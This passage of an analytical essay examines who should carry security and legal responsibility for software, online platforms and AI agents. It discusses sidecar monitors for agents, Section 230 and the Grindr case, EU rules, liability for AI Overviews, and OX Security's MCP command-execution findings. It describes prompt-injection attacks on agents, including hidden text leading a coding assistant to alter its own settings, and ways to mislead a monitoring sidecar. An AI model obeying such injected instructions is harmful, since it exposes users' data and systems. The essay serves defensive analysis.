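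President Trump removed that checking requirement in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide demand for the statements and let each agency decide what assurance it needed. Trump's cybersecurity strategy followed in March 2026, with lighter regulation of industry among its aims. By then, the main surviving parts of the 2023 plan in the United States were voluntary. The European Union went further with its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which will require makers of digital products to ship them secure by default and supply security updates. Most of the act's duties are due to apply from December 2027.

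The American reversal shows that a government can agree with the critics about who should carry the burden and still leave most of it where it was. It doesn't show that the 2023 plan would have failed, since nobody tried its central proposal.

### Where to put security for AI agents

AI agents again raise the question of where to put security controls. In a prompt injection attack, hidden instructions in a hospital letter might lead a clinic's AI summariser to send patients' records to a stranger. Telling the model to protect the records may not help, because the attacker is manipulating the same model that has to follow that instruction.

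*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that each agent should be policed by a separate program, called a "sidecar". Every tool call, message and outside request must pass through the sidecar, which can allow it, remove part of it, refuse it or ask a person to decide. The sidecar gets its rules from a central system that the agents cannot reach. Fixed rules, such as a list of approved destinations, settle simple cases. A second component decides harder cases based on context. For example, it may let an agent share medical details with a health application but not with a restaurant-booking service.

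Tran and colleagues say this design follows the end-to-end argument. The endpoint here is the agent, and an agent manipulated by an attacker cannot reliably stop its own leaks, so something else has to stop them. The 1984 paper contains a close parallel. Saltzer and colleagues thought applications should encrypt their own messages, but accepted that a network might also encrypt all traffic automatically, in case a misbehaving user or program tried to send out information it should not expose.

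Tran and colleagues overstate their case when they write that central control leaves no part of the job to be done elsewhere. By their own account, an attacker could mislead the sidecar by manipulating the context that the agent supplies. The sidecar also cannot track data once an outside service has it, and checking what comes in is much harder than checking what goes out. They present a design but do not test it. Such a sidecar would also pass the clinic's faulty summary, because the summary leaves out an allergy but sends nothing to the wrong person.

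Although the paper describes this as security in the network, the organisation that uses the agents, which in the clinic's case is the deployer, would run the sidecars and set their rules. A hospital group might have staff who can write such rules, but a small clinic would probably need its integrator to supply them. The broad version of the end-to-end argument offers a way to divide the work. Every agent needs a way to enforce rules, so a shared framework could provide one and switch it on by default. Integrators who know the setting would supply the rules themselves, since medical and restaurant agents need different ones.

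A program that inspects everything an agent sends also makes it easy to monitor the people who use the agent. Tran and colleagues do not list this as a limitation of their design, though the design records every decision for later auditing. Clark and Blumenthal observed that mail servers, which many users trust to filter their messages, are also a natural place for a government to intercept those messages. If the clinic rented its sidecar from a supplier, the supplier might hold a detailed record of patients' care.

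Control points can also keep newcomers out. Van Schewick's *Generative End Hosts vs. Generative Networks?* describes how firewalls and devices that let several computers share an address made it very difficult to launch applications that worked differently from existing ones. Inspection equipment also let internet providers identify the applications on their networks and discriminate against some of them. A company that ran sidecars for thousands of customers could similarly block a rival's tools and call it a security measure.

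Even a well-meant control point gives its operator a lot of power. In 2006 Google began putting warnings beside search results for websites that carried hidden malicious code. Zittrain reports that the owners of hacked sites had mostly ignored earlier alerts, but hurried to clean up once visitors stopped coming. The researchers who reviewed the sites were soon swamped with requests, and each warning stayed up until they had checked the site. Zittrain worried about owners whose sites were wrongly labelled and who had nowhere to appeal.

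How much a sidecar has to read depends on the harm it is meant to stop. It needs only the destination to enforce a list of approved destinations, but it has to read the message to stop an agent from telling an approved service too much. The stronger protection therefore lets the sidecar's operator see more of the data. A hospital group that runs its own sidecars can keep that access in-house, but a small clinic would have to trust a supplier. The freedom to choose another supplier would help only if the clinic could switch without rebuilding all its rules.

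## What legal immunity for neutral intermediaries did to those harmed online

A company has more reason to build a safeguard if people can sue it for leaving the safeguard out. Since 1996, people in the United States have mostly been unable to sue an online service over what its users post. Supporters say this immunity made open discussion on the internet possible, while critics say it leaves victims to protect themselves. The American statute does not require a service to stay neutral to receive immunity, though both sides sometimes say it does, and neutrality does matter under some other rules.

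### Carriers, distributors and publishers

Before the internet, a company's liability for other people's words depended largely on how much control it had over those words. A telephone company is a carrier, which transmits whatever callers say and is not liable for it, as the security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *AI and Liability* (2026). A newspaper is a publisher, so if it prints a defamatory quotation, it is liable as though it had written the words itself. Bookshops and newsstands are distributors, which are liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that something they sell is defamatory.

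*Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a report for the US Congress, describes how judges first applied these categories online. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge compared the online service CompuServe to a newsstand and held that it was not liable for defamatory statements in a newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the newsletter and had no reason to know of the statements. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage firm sued another service, Prodigy, over posts on a message board. Prodigy could not read every message in advance, but it used screening software and had "Board Leaders" who deleted offensive posts. A New York judge held that this amounted to editorial control and treated Prodigy as a publisher.

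CompuServe therefore escaped liability because it had not checked what was posted, while Prodigy faced liability because it had tried to moderate its boards. A 2026 policy analysis from the Cato Institute calls this a "moderator's dilemma", in which services have a reason not to moderate even if most users want them to. It adds that the newsstand rule also gave services a reason to avoid learning about problems, because a service lost its protection once somebody told it about one.

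### An immunity that does not require neutrality

Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed. It forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". A separate provision protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Brannon and Holmes quote the legislators' explanation that one purpose was to overrule the Prodigy decision.

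Section 230 was meant to let services act against material they disliked. A service may delete some posts, promote others and remain immune from liability for those it leaves up. Even so, a measure before the California Assembly states that Congress intended a shield for "neutral online platforms". The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property or material that the service itself helped to create.

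In 1997 a federal appeals court extended Section 230 immunity to services that knew about a problem. Someone had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the posts, but he received threatening calls. He asked the company to remove them, and similar ones soon replaced them. The court rejected his argument that Section 230 protected America Online only as a publisher and left it liable as a distributor once it had notice.

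The judges rejected this, reasoning that if every complaint created a risk of liability, a service would have to investigate each one quickly or delete whatever anyone complained about. It would also have a reason not to look for harmful material itself. Most other appeals courts adopted this reading, so a law meant to keep services from being punished for moderating also protected those that ignored the people harmed on them.

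### Where neutrality does matter

American courts brought neutrality back when deciding who had created a piece of content. Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site, required users to choose from set answers about the sex, sexual orientation and family status they wanted in a roommate. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the site had no immunity for those questions. The digital-rights group EFF explains that the judges regarded the site as something like a co-developer of the unlawful preferences. An open comment box would have been a "neutral tool", even if users had typed the same preferences into it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) summarised the test as whether a site "materially contributes" to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com still won in 2012, because the court ruled that the housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

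The European Union tied immunity more closely to neutrality. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempts a host from liability for users' material if the host does not know the material is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a case about counterfeit and unauthorised goods on eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only hosts that remain neutral. eBay would lose it for listings it had promoted or helped to optimise. Even a neutral host would lose it if a careful business in its position would have realised a listing was illegal.

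Such a test could recreate Prodigy's problem by penalising a host for getting involved. The same court reduced that risk in a 2021 case about YouTube, when it held that using software to detect infringing uploads does not by itself make a host "active".

Copyright law in the United States takes a third approach, called notice-and-takedown, which the legal scholar Tyler Ochoa describes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). Under a 1998 statute, a host has a safe harbour for users' infringements only if it removes infringing material promptly once it knows about it or a copyright owner notifies it, and has a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement it could control. It does not have to search for infringements. A user who thinks the complaint is wrong can object, and the host then restores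 the material unless the copyright owner sues.

Someone who owned the copyright in a photograph on a false and dangerous profile could demand the photograph's removal as an infringement. The person endangered by the profile had no comparable procedure under Section 230, and the host had no legal duty to act on the danger.

### Matthew Herrick and Grindr

In October 2016, strangers began arriving at Matthew Herrick's home in New York, expecting sex. His former boyfriend was impersonating him on the dating app Grindr, which Herrick had stopped using about a year earlier. The fake profiles gave his location, and some of the men had been told that any resistance would be part of a rape fantasy. Herrick's lawyers told the Supreme Court that more than 1,100 men came in five months (Goldberg and Ekeland, 2019, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Goldberg (2019), in *Herrick v. Grindr*, put the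 total at more than 1,400 over ten months.

Herrick made 14 police reports and obtained a court order requiring his former boyfriend to stay away, but the visits continued. Before he sued, he and others complained to Grindr about 50 times and received only automatic replies. Grindr's terms prohibited impersonation and allowed the company to remove any profile. Two competing apps, Scruff and Jack'd, banned the former boyfriend after Herrick complained. Scruff, which was smaller than Grindr, also blocked the man's internet address.

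In January 2017 a state judge ordered Grindr to disable the fake profiles. Grindr moved the case to a federal court, where the order soon expired and a judge declined to renew it. Grindr's lawyer told the judge that the company could block an account only by email address, so the abuser could return with a new address. Herrick's lawyers replied that Grindr could have used common tools such as software that recognises repeated photographs.

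Herrick's lawyers tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that the app was a defective product. The federal judge dismissed the case in 2018, before they could obtain Grindr's internal evidence, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. The appeals court held that the alleged design flaws mattered only because they made it easier for the former boyfriend to post his profiles and harder for Grindr to remove them. It treated Grindr's failure to respond as an editorial decision and the app's matching and location features as "neutral assistance", equally available to honest users and "bad actors". The Supreme Court declined to hear Herrick's appeal.

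The judges relied on the neutrality of Grindr's features, and the company's knowledge of the abuse made no difference to their decision. They also rejected Herrick's false advertising claim. Grindr had advertised "digital and human screening tools", but its terms disclaimed any responsibility for monitoring what users posted.

Herrick's experience is close to the shift in responsibility that critics of neutrality describe. He had to turn away visitors one at a time, while Grindr could have acted on the accounts that sent them. But Scruff and Jack'd helped him, even though Section 230 protected them too. Immunity allowed Grindr to do nothing but did not require it to, so a company's own policies can matter as much as the law.

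Some of the facts are also unsettled because no court tested them. Herrick's complaint alleged that Grindr's location feature guided men to him, but his lawyers had agreed at an earlier hearing that the men learned where he was from the former boyfriend's messages. The appeals court's order sets no precedent, as Courthouse News reported in *Grindr Suit Quashed but Big Tech Controversy Endures*. The order also has defenders, including the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who wrote in his blog post *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit* (2019) that he agreed with the judges "100%".

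### What immunity protected

Some people who complain to online services are mistaken or want to silence somebody. Suppose a small forum could be liable for any unlawful post it keeps after a complaint. It receives 1,000 complaints, of which 300 are unfounded, and properly reviewing each one costs $50. It would have to spend $50,000 to save 300 posts that earn it almost nothing, so it would probably delete all 1,000.

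Copyright complaints suggest this danger is real. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found in 2016 that nearly 30% of the automated takedown requests they studied were of questionable validity. A host that ignored such a request risked losing its safe harbour, while obeying it usually risked only annoying a user.

Lawsuits are expensive even for services that win. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, has estimated that getting a meritless case dismissed early can cost as much as $80,000, and small services would probably have found full trials much harder to afford. The immunity was also less complete than either its critics or its supporters often suggested. The legal scholar David Ardia examined Section 230 decisions up to 2009 and found that more than a third of the claims survived the defence, and that courts took nearly a year on average to rule on it.

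In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed the immunity for certain sex trafficking claims and made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote prostitution. Within days of the final vote, Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its personal ads, including those from people who were only looking for a date. The company said it could not take the risk without jeopardising the rest of the site.

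The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence only once. It also found that much of the market had moved to sites based abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. In a 2020 study by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, 72% of the 98 sex workers who answered online reported more financial instability. About a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used websites to screen clients before meeting them.

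This is good evidence that services may drop a whole category of lawful speech when penalties are severe and boundaries unclear. It is weaker evidence of how much harm FOSTA itself caused, because the survey was small, its participants were not a random sample, and the government had seized Backpage, the leading site for such advertisements, days before FOSTA took effect. It also does not show what would happen under a narrower duty, such as having to respond to someone who reports a fake profile that uses his photo.

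### Duties that vary with a company's role

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the hosting exemption but adds duties that depend on a service's role and size. Every host must provide a way to report illegal content and tell whoever reported it what it decided. Online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must also let people challenge those decisions, though most small firms are exempt from the platform rules. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their design creates, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

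The act also lets a host voluntarily look for illegal content without losing its exemption for that reason alone, which addresses the moderator's dilemma. Under these rules Herrick could have demanded an answer from Grindr, but it might not have come quickly, because the act generally requires timely decisions without setting a deadline in hours.

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case that resembled his. Someone had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian marketplace, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that data protection law required the marketplace to check, before publishing such sensitive details, that the advertiser was the person described or had her consent, and that the marketplace could not use the hosting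 exemption to avoid this duty. The ruling protects victims whom a fast takedown would not help, but it also makes anonymous posting harder and imposes costs on small sites.

American law has changed less consistently. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. The Act would not have covered Herrick's profile picture, which only showed him shirtless.

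Courts have also asked what a company did besides carry content. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man the Islamic State killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies without relying on Section 230. It found no sign that they had given the attackers special help, and described the recommendation algorithms as "merely part of that infrastructure". Because the algorithms matched all kinds of content to whoever seemed likely to view it, the justices considered the companies' role too passive to count as aiding the attack.

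Two months later a federal appeals court allowed a claim against a more involved supplier. A girl whom a trafficker had advertised on Backpage sued Salesforce, a business software company. She alleged that Salesforce had sold Backpage customised tools and years of advice to help it grow, when it should have known what Backpage was doing. The judges held that Section 230 did not block her claim, because she wanted to hold Salesforce responsible for its own dealings with Backpage. Salesforce was further from the victim than Grindr had been from Herrick, so distance alone does not protect a supplier.

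Lawyers for injured people have also continued to argue that apps are defective products. *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, says such claims "have yielded mixed results". In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. Their claim was about Snap's own design rather than anything a user had posted. In 2025 the same court rejected a claim against Grindr by a man who said it had matched him with adults when he was 15. The judges thought the duty he proposed would have required Grindr to monitor its users' content.

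### Cox v. Sony and the value of a safe harbour

In March 2026 the Supreme Court sharply narrowed the liability of companies whose customers infringe copyright. Record labels had sent the internet provider Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices about customers who shared music illegally in 2013 and 2014. According to Ochoa, Cox disconnected 32 of these customers over the two years, and hundreds of thousands of others for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

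All nine justices ruled for Cox. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court found that Cox had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. The seven justices in the majority treated these as the only ways to show the required intent, so Cox's knowledge that particular customers were infringing was not enough. For decades, lower courts had also held companies liable if they knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa argues that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. The maker of a video recorder cannot know which buyers will copy films illegally and has no further dealings with them, whereas an internet provider can learn which customers are infringing and decide whether to keep serving them.

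Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but warned that the new rule made the 1998 safe harbour obsolete. The National Law Review reports that Cox's own lawyer had conceded much the same at the hearing. A safe harbour gives a company a reason to act only if it would otherwise face liability. Internet providers no longer face much risk of liability for their customers' infringement, so they have little legal reason to maintain policies against repeat infringers. The same problem would arise if legislators offered AI companies a safe harbour from liability that courts did not impose.

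The outcome also protects people who have done nothing wrong. EFF supported Cox because high-speed internet access has become a necessity, and disconnecting an account can cut off everyone in a household. An internet provider also has fewer options than a host, which can remove one file. One can accept that reasoning and still object to how the court reached its decision. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, the legal scholars Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write that the majority opinion "mischaracterizes precedent".

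### Whether AI output is the company's own speech

All these protections concern material from someone else. Section 230 covers information "provided by another", and a company cannot use it to protect information that the company is responsible, even "in part", for creating. When a user asks a chatbot a question, the model generates the answer. Cox and Wyden, the sponsors of Section 230, said in 2023 that they did not think it covered such answers.

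A court in Munich reached a similar result under German law on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the system had mixed up the publishers with companies that really were disreputable and invented connections between them. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims.

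Under German law, a search engine that lists other people's pages is normally liable only after somebody notifies it of a clear violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), the legal scholar Giovanni Vetrugno explains why the court treated Google's summaries differently. Google's system had combined its sources into statements that none of them contained, so Google was liable for them as its own. The court also reasoned that search engines had this protection because people could hardly use the internet without them, but that ordinary links already make it usable and the summaries are an optional extra.

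Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the summary read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so they refused to make readers responsible for catching the error. The publishers were even less able to prevent the error, because they had no part in the search and could not know who had seen the result.

The ruling was an interim injunction and was not yet final in June, when Google said it would appeal. No decision on appeal appears to have followed by early December. An injunction case of this kind cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, but that court may take up the question through a separate case from Hamm. Vetrugno reports that the judges in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal. Courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had also accepted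 in 2025 that a company could be liable for what its AI system wrote.

Google's best reply is that its summaries "reflect" what is already on the web, as it told The Decoder for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). If a summary accurately repeated a newspaper's false claim, Google would be acting more like a search engine. In the Munich case, no source had made the claim, so the case for liability is strong, but the ruling is a less useful guide to accurate summaries of inaccurate sources.

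The possible cost to Google is large but uncertain. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, which he calculates would mean 16,000 faulty summaries a second if every Google search produced a summary. He notes that most of the errors are harmless, but still thinks liability would be good for users if it made Google improve the system. Liability might also lead Google to show fewer summaries, including accurate ones, about named people and companies, much as Craigslist closed all its personal ads.

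Google both made the AI system and showed its answers to the public, so the Munich court did not have to choose between an upstream maker and a deployer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about a discount, but nobody had asked the tribunal to consider the chatbot's developer. In the clinic, the model maker, the integrator and the deployer are separate companies. The connector that delivers a hospital letter unchanged over MCP resembles a carrier, but the model that summarizes the letter does not. Even if the summary does not count as someone else's speech, a court would still have to decide which of the three companies is responsible for it.

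## The dispute over who secures the Model Context Protocol

Whoever supplies the connector that delivers a hospital letter to the clinic's summariser may not be responsible for the letter's contents, but a badly secured connector can let an intruder into the clinic's computers. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that many products built on MCP had a weakness of this kind. It wanted Anthropic, which created the protocol, to fix the problem at its source. According to OX, Anthropic replied that the software was working as expected and that developers were responsible for checking what they fed into it.

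### Hosts, clients and servers

An MCP host is the AI application that a person uses, such as the clinic's summariser. It connects to servers, which are programs that offer data or tools. The clinic might have separate servers for patients' records, appointments and letters. The Model Context Protocol documentation explains that the host creates a separate component, called a client, to handle the connection to each server.

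A remote server typically serves many clients over a network. A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges text with it through the operating system's standard input and output, or "stdio". The host starts the local server by running a command from its settings, and that command can start any program the host has permission to run.

The maintainers have given hosts the main security role since the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, which included the principle "Host process enforces security boundaries". In the November 2025 version, they warned that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and set out principles on consent, privacy and the safe use of tools. They added that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Implementers "SHOULD" therefore build consent and authorisation into their applications, document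 the security implications, control access to data, follow good security practice and consider privacy.

The revision of 28 July 2026 appears to have kept this wording. The release candidate for the new specification repeated it, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to it. The candidate did drop some principles about servers that ask to use the host's AI model, a feature that the maintainers are phasing out.

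The Model Context Protocol specification follows a convention among internet engineers in which "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reasons, but only when the words are in capitals. The rule that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" uses a lower-case "must", so a product that ignores it may not formally break the standard.

The maintainers are right that a protocol cannot enforce consent. It is a set of rules for messages, and no message can prove that a person read a warning before clicking. But OX's complaint was mainly about the software development kits that the MCP project also publishes. These are libraries of code for building hosts and servers, and code in a kit can block a program from starting.

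### What OX found

OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an application whose settings let a user supply the command for starting a local server. They found that the application would run any command it received. They suspected the LangChain adapter it used, but eventually traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

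In OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the company reported that it had managed to run commands on six live commercial platforms and had sent developers more than 30 reports. It found the weakness in several situations:

- A web application might let strangers fill in the settings for a local server, and so choose a command for the application's own machine to run.
- Hidden text on a web page might lead an AI coding assistant to change its own MCP settings. The assistant Windsurf did this without asking the user, while the others that OX tested needed at least one approval.
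- Someone might publish a malicious server in an online directory. OX got a test entry into nine of 11 directories.

OX estimated that up to 200,000 systems were vulnerable. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about the findings, reports that OX confirmed 7,374 public servers. OX also cited 150 million downloads, but download counts don't measure how many products let an outsider choose the command.

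OX Security sells tools that look for security mistakes, and it added detection of this one, so it stands to gain from alarm about MCP. But its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists five related flaws that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026. One was in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers.

### Anthropic's answer and the case for it

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic answered that the behavior OX reported was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design was "a secure default". ITPro quotes another reply, in which Anthropic said there was no valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. That answer is reasonable for a coding assistant that asks its user first, but it does not help the owner of a web application whose settings page is open to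 strangers, because there the attacker approves the change.

OX relayed Anthropic's replies to the public. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic had issued no standalone statement and did not respond to a request for comment. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to stress that developers are responsible for securing their code.

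Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which sets out the maintainers' position, says that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", so the SDK does not try to protect the host and the server from each other. It adds that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not limit what a program can reach. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce those limits themselves. The policy summary does not directly address the case of an honest host that receives its command from a stranger.

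There is a good technical case for leaving the check to the application. The local connection exists to run programs, and the kit cannot distinguish the clinic IT manager's commands from an intruder's. The application can, because it tracks who has logged in and which settings they may change. This is the end-to-end argument applied to a start command. Similarly, a database runs any valid query from an authorised program, and the program's developer has to keep strangers from writing the query.

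In a reader comment below Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a software developer argued that restricting the start command achieves little if an attacker also controls the program it starts, because the attacker can put the malicious code in the program instead. This objection is strong when a user installs a malicious server from a directory, but weaker for the open settings page, where the attacker may control only the command.

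Strict rules might also slow adoption. In June 2026 a maintainer wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that authorisation and repeated consent prompts were among the biggest difficulties for organisations that manage many connections. But the maintainers have accepted disruption to make MCP easier to run at scale. Their July revision removed features that some existing products depended on, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement acknowledged that developers would have to do some work to migrate.

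### What a fix in the kits would reach

OX asked Anthropic to let the kits start only programs listed in advance in a manifest, or to limit them to approved commands. Its researchers objected to relying on every developer to find and fix the problem, telling ITPro that "developers are not security engineers."

Their case is strongest for developers who do not know the risk exists. Someone who builds a settings page on top of LangChain's adapter may never read the documentation for the kit underneath it. The companies in between did not take responsibility for checking untrusted input either. LangChain told OX that this was up to the application's author, while FastMCP, another framework, said the behaviour followed the MCP specification.

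However, OX overstated what its remedy would achieve. It promised that one change would "instantly" protect every downstream project, but a new kit protects a product only after the product's developer installs it. OX's own research also casts doubt on lists of approved commands, because OX got around the lists already used by Upsonic and Flowise, two products for building agents.

The database comparison suggests a more modest fix. Databases run any valid query, but the libraries developers use to reach them offer a standard way to keep a user's text separate from the query. This makes the safe method easy to use without requiring the database to detect malicious intent. An MCP kit could similarly block a local program from starting unless the developer had specified the program and all its arguments in the application's code. Developers who needed more freedom could turn the restriction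 off.

That would make the kit secure by default when a settings page is open to strangers, because it would reject any command the developer had not named. The developer would still have to decide which programs the application needs. The restriction would not make a malicious server safe if a user had chosen to install it, and a sandbox would be more useful in that case. It would also inconvenience users of coding assistants, who often want to add local servers that the assistant's developer has never heard of. The maintainers could reasonably reject OX's exact proposal and still do more to protect developers who never considered the risk.

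### Ten flaws downstream

OX's April report includes a table of ten flaws in products built on MCP. It marks the flaws in LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched. Upsonic had added a warning, and the other six are marked only as "reported". A later copy of the page, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, showed the same statuses on 25 August.

The table may be unchanged only because OX stopped updating it, so it does not prove that six products remained unsafe for four months. The patched entries are also uncertain. OX's advisory names a fixed version of LiteLLM, but it lists all versions of Bisheng as affected, with an update promised. For DocsGPT, it reports a fix on the company's own website but lists the latest downloadable version as vulnerable. A clinic using the hosted service would therefore have been protected, but one running the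 software itself might not have been.

OX found that only three of ten products had a patch when it published, although the researchers had told the developers about the flaws. That is some evidence against relying on downstream developers to fix such flaws quickly. But the ten are not a random sample of products that use MCP, and products whose developers had already handled the risk would not appear in the table. Developers of the products marked "Reported" may also have been working on a fix, lacked the time for one or not considered the behaviour a flaw.

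Some of the organisations that declined to make changes had plenty of resources, so a missing patch is not always a sign of incapacity. The advisory names 13 projects whose owners rejected OX's reports, including projects from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. According to OX, the owners replied that users were supposed to be able to run code, that other developers were responsible for securing their own products, or that a sandbox already contained the risk. Where a sandbox works, declining to change the kit may be a sound decision. To measure capacity, researchers would have to ask developers what a fix would cost and whether they had the staff to make it.

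### New rules for logins and installations

The July 2026 version of MCP strengthened several security rules, but most of them concern how clients log in to remote servers, which is a different problem from the one OX raised. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that one deployment may involve a user, a host and several clients and servers, with authorisation that crosses organisational boundaries.

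Clients must now check which login server issued a response, but only if the response identifies the server. Login servers "SHOULD" include their identity but are not required to, so some responses may go unchecked. The maintainers expect a future version to make clients reject responses that omit it, according to the Model Context Protocol's release candidate announcement (2026). Clients also must not reuse credentials from one login server with another.

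The rules for local servers had begun to change before OX's report. In July 2025 Den Delimarsky, now one of MCP's lead maintainers, proposed consent requirements for applications that install local servers with one click. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) acknowledged that the specification lacked explicit security requirements for this process. The project has since adopted the proposal, which requires the application to show the exact command it will run, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. Delimarsky accepted that users might still approve malicious commands and that developers might build the consent dialog incorrectly. The proposal included no sample code for developers to copy.

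Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats the consent rule and recommends sandboxing. Together with the specification, it divides some of the main safeguards as follows:

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reject access tokens issued for another service | Server developer | MUST |
| Check which login server sent a response | Client developer | MUST, if the response contains the identity |
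| Include that identity in the response | Login server's operator | SHOULD |
| Show the command and get approval before a one-click installation | Client developer | MUST |
| Run local servers in a sandbox | Client developer | SHOULD |
| Get consent before a tool call | Host developer | "must", in lower case |

The maintainers write these rules, but other people have to follow them. For logins, the maintainers also updated their main kits to match the new version, so developers who use those kits should have at least part of the work done for them. The published list of changes includes no comparable restriction on the commands that start local programs.

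The July revision also removed sessions, which earlier versions could keep open between a client and a server. An attacker who stole a session's identifier might have been able to pose as the user. Now, a server that needs to remember something can give the model a label, such as a number for a shopping basket, and the model passes it back with the next request. This creates new work for the server's developer, who has to check that whoever presents a label is entitled to what it refers to. In the clinic, a records server that skipped this check could send one patient's file to somebody who was only allowed to see another's.

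Akamai, which sells security services, says the revision eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that applications that manage this information badly could expose customers' data. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the overhaul shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The overhaul gave developers a new check to perform, but they also no longer have to protect MCP session identifiers.

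### Who decides now

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX first contacted Anthropic, so the protocol was already vendor-neutral when the company declined to change it. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the official kits, so it still had practical influence over the code in dispute.

The project has since spread some of the work among more people. In April 2026 Delimarsky joined David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, as a lead maintainer, and the project added another core maintainer. Under a rule introduced with the July version, a proposed addition to the standard cannot become final until the project has a test for it. The project also uses these tests to score its official kits, so the maintainers can catch a kit that breaks a new rule, but the tests do not cover the thousands of applications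 that other people build with the kits.

A Security Interest Group now receives reports of threats and passes them to the maintainers who own the relevant part of the project. Its remit, published by the Model Context Protocol, includes working out how a client could verify a server's identity before using it. Such a check could make it harder for an impostor to get into a directory, but it would not show whether a correctly identified author had written a dangerous program.

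### What outside analysts found missing

Outside analysts have generally asked for changes at both levels. In a March paper, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommended improvements to the protocol and safer deployment practices (CoSAI, 2026). The coalition said it was working with Anthropic and the maintainers to keep its recommendations practical. The paper covers only security, not general questions about whether models are safe.

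Syed (2026) goes further in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, writing that the specification contains no binding security requirements. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force without its endorsement, and it expired on 3 December. Its central claim is too strong, because the specification's rules on tokens and login responses are binding. The claim is more accurate for consent to tool calls, where the specification relies on lower-case principles and recommendations.

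Syed identifies six recurring weaknesses in MCP servers. Some servers fetch web addresses without checking where they lead, give tools access to too many files, or pass outside text to the model without screening it for hidden instructions. Others answer requests too early in the connection process, reveal internal details in error messages, or fail to check who is calling. Most of these are mistakes in individual servers, so a clearer specification would help only if developers followed it. Syed built an open-source scanner to detect such flaws but has tested it only on examples made for the purpose. He also recommends that servers wait for an opening exchange of messages, but this no longer applies because the July revision of MCP removed that exchange.

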